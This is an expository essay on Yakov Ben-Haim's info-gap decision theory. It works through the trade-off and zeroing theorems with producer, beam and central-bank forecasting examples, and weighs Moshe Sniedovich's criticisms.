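# The zeroing and trade-off theorems of info-gap theory, and what they imply for maximizing on a wrong model

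## Info-gap models, performance requirements and robustness

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when the decision maker has a best estimate of some unknown quantity but does not reliably know how far off it might be. Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Haifa, developed the theory and presented it in a 2001 book, with a second edition in 2006. The "info-gap" is the distance between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide well. Ben-Haim asks how wrong the estimate can be before a given option stops being good enough, rather than which option does best if the estimate is right. He calls this tolerance for error the option's robustness.

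Two theorems follow from that definition. Robustness falls as the performance requirement rises (trade-off), and it is zero when the requirement equals the result the model predicts (zeroing). Neither is hard to prove, but their implications are harder to settle because they seem to count against the common procedure of building the best model available and picking the option that scores highest on it.

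Info-gap theory came out of engineering. In the Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?*, Ben-Haim traces its development through four stages: the assay of material (measuring how much of a substance a sample holds), mechanical systems, mechanical reliability and, last, the general theory of decision. Researchers have since applied it to conservation biology, medical decisions, finance and homeland security, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, but its form still reflects the engineer's problem. Someone designing a beam can calculate quite precisely how much load it will bear. The loads it will face are much less certain, and records are thinnest for the extreme loads, which matter most. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, starts from the premise that "even our best models are wrong in ways we perhaps cannot even imagine". His slides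 for a 2025 course, *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024), put the designer's task as a near-paradox: "Use the wrong model and data to make the right decision".

### The info-gap model

Ben-Haim (2004), in *Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps*, separates models of systems from models of uncertainty. A system model describes how something works, such as how a beam bends under a load. An uncertainty model describes how reality might differ from the system model. Engineers put nearly all their knowledge into the system model, so they have little left for the uncertainty model. An info-gap model is an uncertainty model designed to require very little knowledge.

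Write u for the unknown, which may be a single number, a list of numbers or a whole function, and ũ for the nominal estimate, the best available value of it. An info-gap model U(h, ũ) is a family of sets of possible values of u, one set for each h ≥ 0. The number h is the horizon of uncertainty, the size of the error under consideration (Ben-Haim's older papers use α). The family obeys two axioms:

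- Nesting: if h ≤ h′, then U(h, ũ) ⊆ U(h′, ũ). Allowing a larger error never rules out a value that a smaller error allowed.
- Contraction: U(0, ũ) = {ũ}. With no error at all, the estimate is the only possibility.

Together, nesting and contraction put ũ inside every set in the family. Ben-Haim's *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty* (1999) had two further axioms, which made the sets keep their shape when moved to a new centre and expand in proportion to h. By 2004 he treated only nesting and contraction as common to all info-gap models, and anything more as extra structure.

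The simplest form bounds the absolute error:

U(h, ũ) = {u : |u − ũ| ≤ h}

Ben-Haim's 1999 example is a thin-walled cylinder, like the casing of a missile. The design gives a radius at every point on its surface, and U(h, ũ) holds every shape that stays within h of that radius everywhere. Here h has units, millimetres perhaps. Often, though, a person has a better sense of percentages than of amounts, and then the fractional form fits better:

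U(h, ũ) = {u : |u − ũ| / |ũ| ≤ h}

So h = 0.2 means the estimate may be off by up to 20% in either direction. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, uses this for toxic waste in a river. Chemical reactions and absorption remove the waste at a rate that depends on temperature, concentration and many other factors. An accurate model of the rate would be very expensive, so the analyst uses a rough one and lets the true rate differ from it by an unknown fraction. An earthquake may depart wildly from the typical pattern, but only for a short time, so there he bounds the total squared deviation over time instead of the deviation at each moment. He recommends choosing the strictest family of sets consistent with what one already knows.

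The uncertainty has two levels. At a given h, nobody knows which value of u in the set is the true one, and nobody knows h either. The family has no stated largest set, and it does not make any value of u more likely than another.

Info-gap models leave out probabilities deliberately. Ben-Haim connects this choice to the economist Frank Knight's "true uncertainty", for which no objective probability exists, and argues that ignorance should not be represented by a uniform probability distribution. He borrows an example from Keynes. Suppose we know only that a substance's density lies between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre. If we assign density a uniform distribution, the probability that it exceeds 1.5 is three quarters. But the same knowledge implies that one gram has a volume between 1/3 and 1 cubic centimetre. If we assign volume a uniform distribution instead, the probability of the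 same event, a volume below 2/3, is one half. The example is a good argument against uniform distributions, but not against a person who has reasons for a particular non-uniform one, and a Bayesian would say that people usually have such reasons.

A theorem in Ben-Haim's 1999 article limits how far h can be interpreted as a probability. Suppose the probability of a set depended only on its size h, and not on where it was centred. In the usual info-gap models, any number of separate sets of size h fit into the space, so each must have probability zero, or the total would exceed 1. But the sets also grow with h until they cover any region, so the whole space is a union of countably many zero-probability sets and cannot have probability 1. Therefore no such probability exists. This result depends on treating all centres alike. Around one fixed estimate, any distribution over u gives each set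 a probability that never falls as h increases.

### Requirements and robustness

The analysis also needs a reward function R(q, u), which is the reward that option q earns if the unknown turns out to be u, and a performance requirement r_c, which is the lowest acceptable reward. The reward can be profit, the life of a machine or any other quantity where more is better.

Setting such a standard and looking for something that meets it is what Herbert Simon, the psychologist and economist, called satisficing. It differs from optimizing in that several options will usually qualify, which leaves the decision maker some freedom. Ben-Haim uses the freedom to protect against error. His measure, as he writes it in Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, is

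ĥ(q, r_c) = max{h : min over u in U(h, ũ) of R(q, u) ≥ r_c}

The robustness of an option q at r_c is the greatest error in the estimate at which q is still certain to meet that requirement. For each horizon h, the worst value of u in U(h, ũ) gives the least reward that q can earn if the error is no bigger than h. The robustness is the largest h at which this guaranteed reward still reaches r_c. If q falls short even at h = 0, when the estimate is exactly right, no h meets this condition and Ben-Haim sets the robustness to zero.

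(Strictly the "max" is a least upper bound, since the passing values of h may creep up to a limit without including it.)

A beam resting on a support at each end is an example in which the inequality is reversed, because a smaller bending moment is better. The estimated load is φ̃ newtons per metre, and the true load may differ from that by up to h at any point. For a beam of length L, the greatest possible bending moment is then (φ̃ + h)L²/8, and the beam fails if the bending moment exceeds a critical value M_c. Setting the greatest moment equal to M_c and solving for h gives the robustness, ĥ = 8M_c/L² − φ̃. A shorter or stronger beam is therefore more robust.

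The calculation uses the worst case within each set, but there is no overall worst case because h has no stated upper limit. The analyst instead solves for the h beyond which the reward could fall below r_c. Ben-Haim also defines a counterpart, opportuneness, which is the smallest h at which a windfall reward far above r_c becomes possible.

Info-gap's decision rule, robust satisficing, fixes r_c and then selects the option with the greatest robustness at that value. The ranking of options can change with r_c, and Ben-Haim accepts that the theory therefore gives no single rational decision. He presents ĥ as a tool for comparing options and leaves the choice of r_c to the decision maker.

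The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that there is little new here. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) he identifies robustness with the "radius of stability", a notion from around 1960. This is the radius of the largest circle around the estimate within which the option still meets its requirement. The identification seems mathematically right, and the theorems hold under either name. His more serious objection is that such measures are "local". Robustness is measured outwards from ũ, so if ũ is a poor guess, an option can meet its requirement for a long way around it and still fail at the true value. Ben-Haim partly addresses this in his 2020 notes, where large robustness supports a decision only if the sets represent realistic variation and include, at some h, something close to the real system. The robustness formula cannot be used to check whether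 the sets meet that condition.

Robustness also depends on the scale used to measure the error, much as the even spread of probability did. Suppose the same substance has an estimated density of 2. Option A fails if the density is below 1.4 and option B fails if it is above 2.7, so with an absolute error bound on density, A's robustness is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, and B is more robust. If we instead use the volume of a gram, estimated at 0.5, A fails above about 0.71 and B fails below about 0.37. Their robustness is then about 0.21 and 0.13, so A is more robust, though the facts are the same. The instruction to fit the sets to prior information may settle which scale to use if there is enough information. Otherwise, the ranking depends partly on the analyst's choice of scale.

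### A producer with an uncertain price

The rest of the argument is easier to follow with one small example in hand. A producer chooses how much to make, q, before learning the price u. The estimate of the price is ũ = 10, and producing q costs q²/2, so the reward is the profit

R(q, u) = uq − q²/2

The price may be off by up to h, which is the absolute-error model U(h, 10) = {u : |u − 10| ≤ h}.

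For any positive output the worst price in the set is the lowest one, 10 − h. The guaranteed profit is therefore (10 − h)q − q²/2. To meet the requirement this must be at least r_c, and rearranging for h gives

ĥ(q, r_c) = 10 − q/2 − r_c/q

or zero if that is negative. Suppose the producer makes 10 units and needs a profit of 30. The robustness is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, and a price of 8 does indeed bring in 80 against a cost of 50. If the producer needs 60 instead, the formula gives −1. Even a price of exactly 10 yields only 50, so the robustness is zero. As long as r_c is not negative, ĥ stays below 10, and the awkward possibility of a negative price never comes into it.

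The same expression can be written (10q − q²/2 − r_c)/q. The numerator is the margin, the amount by which the predicted profit exceeds the requirement. The denominator is the sensitivity, the drop in guaranteed profit for each unit increase in h. Here the sensitivity is q, because a producer with more to sell loses more when the price slips. Robustness has the same form for the vibrating beam in Ben-Haim's 2024 slides and for a manufacturer in Ben-Haim's *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (2000) who knows the price but is unsure of the cost. With a fractional error bound, the producer's robustness values are all divided by 10, so 2 becomes 0.2, or 20%, and the order of the options stays the same.

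If the estimate is right, profit is 10q − q²/2. Setting its derivative, 10 − q, to zero gives the nominal optimum q* = 10, with a predicted reward of 50.

A maximizer picks the option with the highest reward on the model, which here means making 10 units. A misspecified model differs from the truth in its parameters (the price is 8, not 10) or in its form (the price drops as the producer sells more, while the model holds it constant). If the price turns out to be 8, the maximizer earns 30 instead of the predicted 50. The shortfall is the predicted reward minus the earned reward, here 20. Regret is the reward of the option that was actually best minus the earned reward. At a price of 8, the best option was to make 8 units for a profit of 32, so the regret is 2. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, such as a reward model learned from people's judgements. A Goodhart effect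 is a divergence between a proxy and what it stands for, caused by optimizing the proxy.

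## How robustness falls as the performance requirement rises

The producer who makes 10 units has a robustness of 5 − r_c/10, where r_c is the profit they require. Their robustness is zero if they require 50, the profit the estimate predicts. If they require 40 it is 1, because a price of 9 brings in 90 against a cost of 50. It rises to 2 at 30 and 3 at 20, because the price can fall further before they miss a lower requirement. The trade-off theorem extends this to every option, in a weak form that always holds and a strict form that needs some conditions.

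### The weak form

In the weak form of the trade-off theorem, ĥ(q, r₁) ≥ ĥ(q, r₂) for any option q and any two requirements r₁ < r₂, so robustness never increases as the requirement rises.

If a horizon h secures r₂, every u in U(h, ũ) gives a reward of at least r₂. Those rewards are also at least r₁, so h secures r₁ too. The horizons that secure r₂ are therefore a subset of those that secure r₁, and the largest horizon that secures r₂ cannot exceed the largest that secures r₁. If no horizon secures r₂, its robustness is zero by definition, which is the lowest possible value.

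The proof does not use nesting, contraction or any property of the reward function. The same reasoning also works with probabilities. Under any probability distribution over prices, the chance of earning at least 30 is never lower than the chance of earning at least 40. The weak form is therefore close to a truism, and notes from the Technion (2016) present the trade-off in that spirit, as something that "quantifies the intuition of any healthy pessimist".

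### The strict form

In the strict form, ĥ(q, r₁) > ĥ(q, r₂), so any increase in the requirement reduces robustness. Let G(h) be the guaranteed reward of q at horizon h. G never rises as h grows, because the sets are nested and adding possibilities cannot improve the worst case. Suppose G is continuous and the robustness at some requirement r is positive and finite. Then the guaranteed reward at the horizon ĥ(q, r) is exactly r. If it were above r, a slightly larger h would also meet the requirement, and if it were below r, a slightly smaller h would already fail to meet it.

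If r₁ and r₂ had the same robustness, the guaranteed reward at that horizon would have to equal both, which is impossible.

The robustness curve is the guaranteed-reward curve with its axes swapped. For the producer, G(h) = 50 − 10h, and solving G(h) = r_c for h again gives a robustness of 5 − r_c/10. If G drops suddenly at some horizon, every requirement inside the gap has the same robustness, so the strict form of the trade-off fails.

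With a pass/fail reward, robustness can stay the same as the requirement rises. Suppose the producer cares only about repaying a loan, which takes a profit of 30, and scores the outcome 1 if they repay and 0 if they don't. The price must be at least 8 for them to repay, so the guaranteed score is 1 up to h = 2 and 0 beyond it. Requirements of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 therefore all have a robustness of 2. If the producer sets the requirement on profit instead, the strict trade-off returns, and requiring 31 gives slightly less robustness than requiring 30.

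A small drop in the requirement can also make robustness unlimited. If a government promised to buy at a price of 8, the guaranteed profit on 10 units would fall to 30 at h = 2 and stay there. Lowering the requirement from 31 to 30 would then raise the robustness from 1.9 to infinity.

The strict form also does not cover requirements that the option cannot meet even if the estimate is right. With 10 units, requirements of 60 and 70 both have zero robustness. Slides from the Technion (2025) discuss fitting a model of force and displacement to data, where the requirement is a limit on the squared error. They state that one limit is stricter than another if and only if its robustness is lower. Lower robustness does always imply a stricter limit, by the weak form. But a stricter limit does not have lower robustness when both limits are too strict for the model to meet, because both then have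 zero robustness.

### Ben-Haim's gambler's theorems

Ben-Haim proved the strict form in 2000 and called it a "gambler's theorem". He assumed both robustness values are positive and finite and the reward function is uniformly continuous, which means that for any tolerance, there is a single size such that any change in u smaller than it changes the reward by less than the tolerance, whatever the value of u. His info-gap models at the time also obeyed linear expansion, the axiom that the sets grow in proportion to h.

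At the key step of the proof, Ben-Haim cites only uniform continuity and nesting, which are not quite sufficient. Suppose the price sets are |u − 10| ≤ h for h up to 1, and |u − 10| ≤ h + 1 after that. These sets are nested and contract to the estimate, and the producer's profit is linear in the price. Yet the guaranteed profit drops from 40 to 30 as h passes 1, so every requirement from 30 to 40 has a robustness of 1. Linear expansion rules out such jumps when the sets are bounded, because every point in a slightly larger set then lies close to some point in the smaller one, and uniform continuity keeps the worst rewards close as well. Since Ben-Haim no longer requires linear expansion, the strict theorem does not cover every model he now counts as info-gap.

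Ben-Haim called the trade-off theorem a gambler's theorem because the decision maker has to pick a point on the robustness curve. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001), he describes this as deciding how much security to exchange for reward. He compares it to gambling, although the calculation does not involve chance.

A corollary in the 2000 paper shows that switching to a different option whenever the requirement rises does not avoid the trade-off. Let q₁ and q₂ be the most robust options at a lower requirement r₁ and a higher requirement r₂. By the theorem, q₂ is more robust at r₁ than at r₂. Because q₁ is the most robust option at r₁, it is at least as robust there as q₂. So the greatest robustness available is higher at r₁ than at r₂. In the producer's case, the greatest robustness any output can give is 10 − √(2r_c), which is 6 for a requirement of 8 and 2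 for a requirement of 32.

A second gambler's theorem covers opportuneness, the smallest error at which a windfall becomes possible. If the price can be as high as 10 + h, the best possible profit on 10 units is 50 + 10h. A windfall of 70 becomes possible at h = 2, and a windfall of 80 only at h = 3. The weak version of the proof mirrors the earlier one, because any horizon that allows the larger windfall also allows the smaller. For a fixed option, then, aiming for a higher profit worsens both robustness and opportuneness. Changing the option may improve one at the expense of the other.

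### The slope as the price of robustness

To raise the robustness of producing 10 units from 1 to 2, the producer has to lower the requirement from 40 to 30. Tolerating each additional unit of price error therefore lowers the requirement by 10 units of reward, which is the sensitivity again. On a graph of robustness against the requirement, the slope is −1/10. A steeper curve means that the same reduction in the requirement gains more robustness.

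Other linear cases work the same way. For the vibrating beam in Ben-Haim's 2024 slides, the requirement is an upper limit on how far the beam may deflect. The curve therefore rises as the limit gets looser, and the price depends on how strongly the beam responds to a load. In the 2001 paper, the robustness of a portfolio is

ĥ(q, r_c) = (qᵀũ − r_c) / √(qᵀW⁻¹q)

where q lists the amounts invested, ũ lists the estimated future values of the holdings, and the matrix W records how much those values tend to vary, separately and together. The price is the denominator. It looks like the standard deviation of a portfolio, and it rises when the money goes into holdings that vary a lot, but Ben-Haim attaches no probabilities to it.

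When the guaranteed reward is not linear in h, the reward given up for each extra unit of robustness changes along the curve. Ben-Haim, Demertzis and Van den End (2017), in *Fundamental uncertainty and unconventional monetary policy*, estimated a model of the euro-area economy on data from 1990 to 2015 and treated three of its coefficients as uncertain, with h measured in standard errors. They set a limit on a loss, defined as the squared gap between inflation and its target plus half the squared output gap. In the first quarter of the forecast, raising robustness from 0 to 2 means accepting a loss of 1.66 instead of 1.37. In the next quarter it means accepting 1.86 instead of 1.30, which is nearly twice the increase.

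The limit required for a robustness of 3 rises from 7.2 in the fourth quarter to 16.9 in the fifth and 164 in the eighth. Ben-Haim and colleagues take this to mean that the model's predictions are of little use after four or five quarters. That seems right for the model they tested, which included financial stress and debt, though simpler versions did better.

For a given limit on cost, the robustness function gives the largest error that can occur without the cost exceeding that limit. The extra money needed per unit of protection comes from the slope of the function's curve. People sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Application of information gap decision theory in practical energy problems* (2019), a review, describes the function itself as showing how much more money someone should pay to avoid harm.

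### Revising the requirement

Ben-Haim does not expect people to choose r_c before they see the curve. In his 2000 paper's example of a manufacturer with an uncertain cost, the greatest robustness available at each requirement is proportional to 1 + 0.5/r_c for the parameter values he plots. This expression falls from 6 to 3.5 as the requirement rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but only from 1.56 to 1.5 as it rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

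When the required profit is low, a manufacturer who settles for slightly less gains a lot of robustness. When it is high, there is little robustness left to lose, and Ben-Haim suggests that someone willing to accept so little might as well "go to the limit" and demand a very large profit.

This suggestion looks risky. In his example, the output that gives the greatest robustness grows with the square of the requirement, so doubling the requirement quadruples the output. If the cost error then exceeds the robustness, each further unit of error costs the manufacturer four times as much as it would have at the original output. Robustness doesn't reflect this larger loss, because it measures only how big the error can get before the requirement is missed.

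The curve can also help people work out what they want. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three methods for making decisions under severe uncertainty, recommends using robustness curves to elicit what losses decision makers would accept. But revising the requirement makes sense only if it is an aspiration. If the producer needs 40 to pay their debts, they gain nothing from learning that 30 would be safer.

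### What the theorem leaves out

When the producer lowers the requirement from 40 to 30 and still makes 10 units, they face the same price and earn the same profit. The robustness doubles only because they now count fewer outcomes as failures. For a single option, then, the trade-off is between the size of a promise, for instance to a lender, and its safety. It affects the producer's results only if it leads them to choose a different option.

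The theorem also does not compare options with each other. Another text from the Technion (2016) summarizes it as the claim that designers get higher quality only by accepting lower robustness. That is true of one option at two requirements, and of the most robust options at two requirements. It is not true of two options picked at random. Making 14 units has a predicted profit of 42 and a robustness of about 0.86 at a requirement of 30. Making 10 units has a predicted profit of 50 and a robustness of 2 at the same requirement, so it is better on both counts. (An option with a lower predicted profit can also be the more robust one, which is a separate result.)

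The theorem also doesn't give the probability of meeting a requirement. If the price never strays more than 0.5 from 10, a producer who cuts the requirement from 40 to 20 raises their robustness from 1 to 3 but is no safer, because they were already certain to meet a requirement of 40. If the price often falls to 7.5, the same cut makes the producer much safer, even though the robustness curve is the same in both cases.

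### Informative and reliable assertions

Ben-Haim has since applied the same argument to intelligence analysis in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2026). In this setting, the performance requirement is precision. "China will invade Taiwan within six months" is more informative than "China will invade Taiwan within six years", but new evidence can overturn it more easily.

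Suppose an analyst's best estimate of some duration is s̃, and the estimate may be off by w or more. With the uncertainty sets |s − s̃|/w ≤ h, the assertion that the duration is at most s_c has a robustness of (s_c − s̃)/w, so tightening the bound by w lowers its robustness by 1. Ben-Haim suggests that a bound 2w or 3w above the estimate may count as reliable. If such a bound is too imprecise to be useful, the analyst reports that no useful and reliable estimate is available.

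He also proves a general version, without numbers, for assertions on a single scale where lower values are more informative. Any evidence that refutes "within six years" also refutes "within six months", and some evidence refutes only the second. As before, this set inclusion shows that the vaguer assertion is at least as robust. To show that it is strictly more robust, one must also show that evidence refuting only the sharper assertion appears at a smaller horizon than evidence refuting both.

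For the six-month claim, he scores six qualities, such as redundancy and flexibility, based mainly on China's military capabilities, and rates the claim's robustness between moderate and high. He calls the exercise hypothetical. The scores seem to measure an invasion's ability to withstand setbacks more than the prediction's ability to withstand new evidence. He does not score the six-year claim, so the example doesn't show the trade-off.

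He also argues that if new evidence makes an assertion more informative over time, its robustness to future evidence must fall. This seems wrong, because the theorem compares two requirements under the same estimate and the same sets, and new evidence can change the estimate and the sets. If the estimate is 12 months and w is 3 months, "within 18 months" has a robustness of 2. If better evidence leaves the estimate alone and cuts w to 1 month, "within 15 months" has a robustness of 3, so the new assertion is both more informative and more robust than the old one.

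## Why a predicted result has no robustness

As the requirement on an option rises, its robustness falls, and normally reaches zero somewhere. The zeroing theorem places that point at the reward the model predicts for the option. In the producer's case this takes one line to check. Making q units has a predicted profit of 10q − q²/2, and with that profit as the requirement,

ĥ(q, 10q − q²/2) = 10 − q/2 − (10q − q²/2)/q = 0

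for every output above zero. The nominal optimum of 10 units is therefore not a special case. Making 2 units has no robustness at its predicted profit of 18 either, although nobody would call that plan ambitious. In both cases a price of 9.99 is enough to miss the target.

### The lemma and its proof

In his 2005 handbook chapter, Ben-Haim proves a lemma about any design and then applies it to optimal ones. He works with quantities such as stress, where less is better and the requirement is an upper limit. The same reasoning applies to rewards, except that more is better and the requirement is a lower limit.

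Besides an info-gap model, the lemma needs the reward to be what Ben-Haim calls "unsatiated". This means that the worst reward in U(h, ũ) gets strictly lower whenever h increases. (Nesting guarantees only that the worst reward never improves.) If the reward is unsatiated at q, and r_c = R(q, ũ), then ĥ(q, r_c) = 0. The proof has three steps:

1. By contraction, U(0, ũ) contains only ũ. The worst reward at h = 0 is therefore R(q, ũ), which equals r_c, so the option meets its requirement if there is no error.
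2. Take any h above zero, however small. Since the reward is unsatiated, the worst reward at h is strictly below the worst reward at zero. It is therefore below r_c, and the option could miss its requirement.
3. Zero is then the only horizon at which the option is certain to meet r_c, so its robustness is zero.

The proof never compares q with another option, so it applies equally to good and bad ones.

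Robustness can be pictured as a radius of stability, which Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, describes as the distance from the estimate to the nearest point of failure. When the requirement equals the predicted reward, the estimate lies on the edge of the region where the option succeeds, so this distance is zero.

A design often has to meet several requirements at once. Its robustness is then the largest h at which it is certain to meet all of them. Ben-Haim assumes that every performance function is unsatiated, but one is enough, because a design that could miss even one requirement at every positive h has zero robustness.

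### Optimal and Pareto-efficient designs

Ben-Haim's theorem applies the lemma to optimal and Pareto-efficient designs. With one requirement, the optimal design is the one that performs best if ũ is right. With several requirements, there may be no design that is best at everything, so he uses Pareto efficiency. A design is Pareto efficient if any other design that improves one aspect of performance makes another worse. He proves that an optimal or Pareto-efficient design with unsatiated performance functions has zero robustness when the requirements equal its predicted performance.

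His example is a cantilever, a beam clamped at one end, under an estimated load of φ̃ newtons per metre. The engineer chooses the beam's thickness at each point, aiming for both a low mass and a low maximum stress. For a given mass, the best shape is a straight taper from the clamp to the tip, which makes the stress equal along the whole length. Lighter tapers have higher stress, so the best tapers of different masses form a curve of Pareto-efficient designs.

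Suppose the true load may differ from φ̃ by up to h at any point, and let σ* be the stress that the model predicts for a given taper. The robustness of the taper at a stress limit σ_c then simplifies to

ĥ = φ̃(σ_c/σ* − 1)

This is zero if the limit is σ*. If the limit is 20% higher, the beam tolerates loads up to 20% above the estimate. (The mass does not depend on the load, so it is not unsatiated, and the theorem as Ben-Haim states it does not quite cover an engineer who counts mass among the requirements. He avoids the problem by holding the mass fixed. In any case, the stress alone gives the result.)

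Ben-Haim concludes that an engineer who wants reliable performance must move off the Pareto-efficient curve. One way is to keep the taper and accept a higher stress limit. Another is to keep σ* as the limit and add material. Ben-Haim adds an even layer along the whole beam as a safety factor. To tolerate a 20% overload, the layer has to be about 9.5% as thick as the original beam is at the clamp, which makes the beam about 19% heavier.

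But the engineer could get the same robustness by thickening the taper in proportion, which adds only about 9.5% to the mass. The thicker taper is also Pareto efficient, so the engineer can keep an efficient design but has to promise less than the model predicts for it. If they promised the lower stress that the model predicts for the thicker beam, its robustness would be zero again. As Ben-Haim points out, the taper is also the most robust beam of its mass at any stress limit it can meet. Wanting robustness is therefore no reason to build a different shape in this example.

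### The exact condition, and where it fails

Ben-Haim's unsatiated condition is stronger than the proof needs, since the second step only compares positive horizons with zero. It is sufficient that every set U(h, ũ) with h above zero contains some u at which the option does worse than at ũ, because the option then cannot guarantee the predicted reward at any positive horizon. This condition is also necessary, because if the set at some positive horizon contains no such u, the option guarantees the predicted reward there, and its robustness is at least that large.

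With the government's promise to buy at a price of 8, the guaranteed profit on 10 units stops falling at h = 2, so the reward is not unsatiated. But the robustness at a profit of 50 is still zero, because a price slightly below 10 gives a profit below 50.

Zeroing holds under an absolute error bound whenever the reward has a non-zero gradient at ũ, meaning that it rises or falls at some definite rate as u moves away from the estimate. A small step in the downhill direction then reduces the reward, and an absolute bound permits a small step in every direction, so every set contains a worse u. The same is true under a fractional bound if no part of the estimate is zero. That condition is needed because a fractional bound allows no error in a part estimated as zero. For the producer, the gradient is q, so the theorem holds for every output above zero.

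Zeroing can hold or fail where the gradient is zero. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of their error. If they forecast exactly ũ, the gradient at ũ is zero, but any error increases the penalty, so zeroing holds. It would fail if no small error made the outcome worse.

The simplest exception is a reward that does not depend on u. A producer who makes nothing earns zero at any price, so their robustness at the predicted profit of zero is unlimited. A less obvious exception is in the same 2005 chapter, where Ben-Haim chooses a driving force to push a vibrating system as far as possible by a deadline. He concludes that the predicted displacement has no robustness for any driving force. In his numerical example, though, the error in the model has a known shape and an unknown size. A force that pushes first one way and then the other, in the right proportions, can make the effects of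 that error cancel out while still moving the system. Sensitivity to the error is then zero, so the system ends up where the model predicts, however large the error is.

Zeroing also fails if the reward is capped and the estimate lies above the point where the cap takes effect. Suppose a regulator forbids the producer to charge more than 9, while the market price is still estimated at 10. The nominal optimum is then 9 units, with a predicted profit of 40.5. The profit doesn't change unless the market price falls below 9, so this optimum has a robustness of 1 at its predicted profit. The pass/fail reward for repaying a loan is also capped, and the robustness there was 2 at the predicted score of 1.

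If prices move only in whole units, the sets |u − 10| ≤ h contain only 10 until h reaches 1. Every output then has a robustness of at least 1 at its predicted profit, because any error in the price must be at least 1.

The exception to zeroing most likely to matter in practice arises when errors can go in only one direction, and that direction is harmless or helpful. In *Modeling and Design of a Hertzian Contact*, Ben-Haim (2012) considers a steel ball pressed against a bronze one. The metal may have become stiffer than estimated, by an unknown amount, but not softer. He requires the balls to compress by at least a certain distance. Extra stiffness reduces the compression, so zeroing holds, and a load of 1,000 newtons has no robustness when the required compression is the predicted 22.6 micrometres. If he had instead required the compression not to exceed a limit, the estimated stiffness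 would have been the worst case, and the load would have had unlimited robustness even with the limit set at the predicted value. He presents zeroing as a basic property of all info-gap robustness functions, which is too general.

One of Ben-Haim's own examples is an exception. In *Info-Gap Forecasting and the Advantage of Sub-Optimal Models*, Ben-Haim (2009) considers forecasting the European Central Bank's overnight lending rate on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks in the United States. The rate was 5.25% and had been stable for over a year, so his nominal estimate is that it will stay at 5.25%. There were economic reasons to expect a cut, so his info-gap model allows the rate to fall by any fraction h but never rise.

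A forecast of 4.83% will be off by 0.42 percentage points if the estimate of 5.25% is right. If the true rate is lower than the estimate, the error shrinks until the rate reaches 4.83% and then grows, exceeding 0.42 only when the rate drops below 4.41%, which is 16% below the estimate. The forecast therefore has a robustness of 0.16 at its own predicted error. Earlier in the paper, Ben-Haim states that robustness is zero at the predicted error for any choice of forecast, unless the uncertainty has no effect in either direction. In fact, robustness is also positive if the rate can move in only one direction and the forecaster has shifted the forecast that way.

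Even with one-sided errors, a requirement stricter than the predicted result still has zero robustness. Ben-Haim overlooks this when he chooses 4.83. He wants a forecast whose error is at most 2% of the 5.25% rate for any fall of up to 10%, and writes that 4.83 guarantees this. But if the bank had left the rate alone, the forecast would have missed by 8%, so by his own formula its robustness at a 2% error is zero. The smallest error that any forecast can guarantee for falls of up to 10% is 5%, which requires forecasting a 5% cut. The bank did cut the rate, to 4.75%, so 4.83 turned out to be close.

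### What is wrong with "the optimum has no robustness"

People often shorten the theorem to the claim that optimal choices have no robustness, and Sniedovich collects examples in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. Carmel and Ben-Haim, writing about animal foraging, state that "a maximal energy-intake strategy has zero robustness to info gaps". Ben-Haim's 2006 book has a similar sentence about maximal utility. Sniedovich rightly objects that such claims mean nothing until someone specifies the requirement.

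Making 10 units has zero robustness at a requirement of 50, but positive robustness at any lower one. No other output has any robustness at 50 either. Still, the optimum of 10 units needs the lowest price to earn 50. It needs a price of 10, whereas 8 units would need 10.25 and 14 units about 10.57. The robustness values don't reflect this difference because Ben-Haim's convention sets robustness to zero both for an option that only just meets its requirement when the estimate is right and for one that fails even then.

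In a counterexample by Sniedovich, someone divides 10 units between two options with uncertain returns, estimated at 6 and 5 per unit. Putting everything into the first option has the highest predicted reward, 60. This choice can tolerate an error of 3 when the requirement is 30, but has zero robustness when the requirement is 60. The split that info-gap's rule recommends at a requirement of 30, 6 units in the first and 4 in the second, also has zero robustness at 60, because its predicted reward is only 56.

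The short and accurate versions sometimes appear in the same source. *Info-Gap Analysis of Estimation and Forecasting* (Ben-Haim, 2024) fits a straight line to measurements of force and displacement, when the true relationship may include a cubic term of unknown size. One slide lists "zero robustness to model error" as a feature of the best-fitting line. A later slide compares three lines, with slopes of 1.87 (the best fit), 1.81 and 1.75 and mean squared errors of 0.34, 0.39 and 0.55. Each line has zero robustness when the largest acceptable error equals its own mean squared error, so Ben-Haim's comment there that no model performs "as advertised" is correct for all three. If the largest acceptable error is 0.55, the best-fitting line has positive robustness and the line with slope 1.75 has none.

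His wording in a 2019 book chapter is also more careful. Its abstract, which Sniedovich reproduces in his review, describes predicted outcomes as lacking robustness and does not mention optimal decisions.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Sniedovich mainly objects that zeroing is true but trivial. He argues in the *Frequently Asked Questions* that maximizing predicted reward and maximizing robustness are different problems, so nobody should be surprised if the solution to one scores badly on the other. He quotes the economist Jan Odhnoff, who in 1965 called it "a triviality" that an optimal result can be unsatisfactory in a satisficing model. The claim that the optimum has no robustness is typically false when the requirement is below the optimum's predicted reward. When the requirement equals that reward, the claim is correct but applies to every option, so it cannot count against the optimum.

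Sniedovich allows an exception but states it too narrowly. He writes that the optimum can have positive robustness at its predicted reward only if its reward is constant around the estimate. In fact, the reward only has to stay at or above the predicted value near the estimate. If the producer's price could go up but not down, making 10 units would have unlimited robustness at a profit of 50, even though the profit would vary with the price. This error does not affect his argument, which concerns the ordinary cases where zeroing holds.

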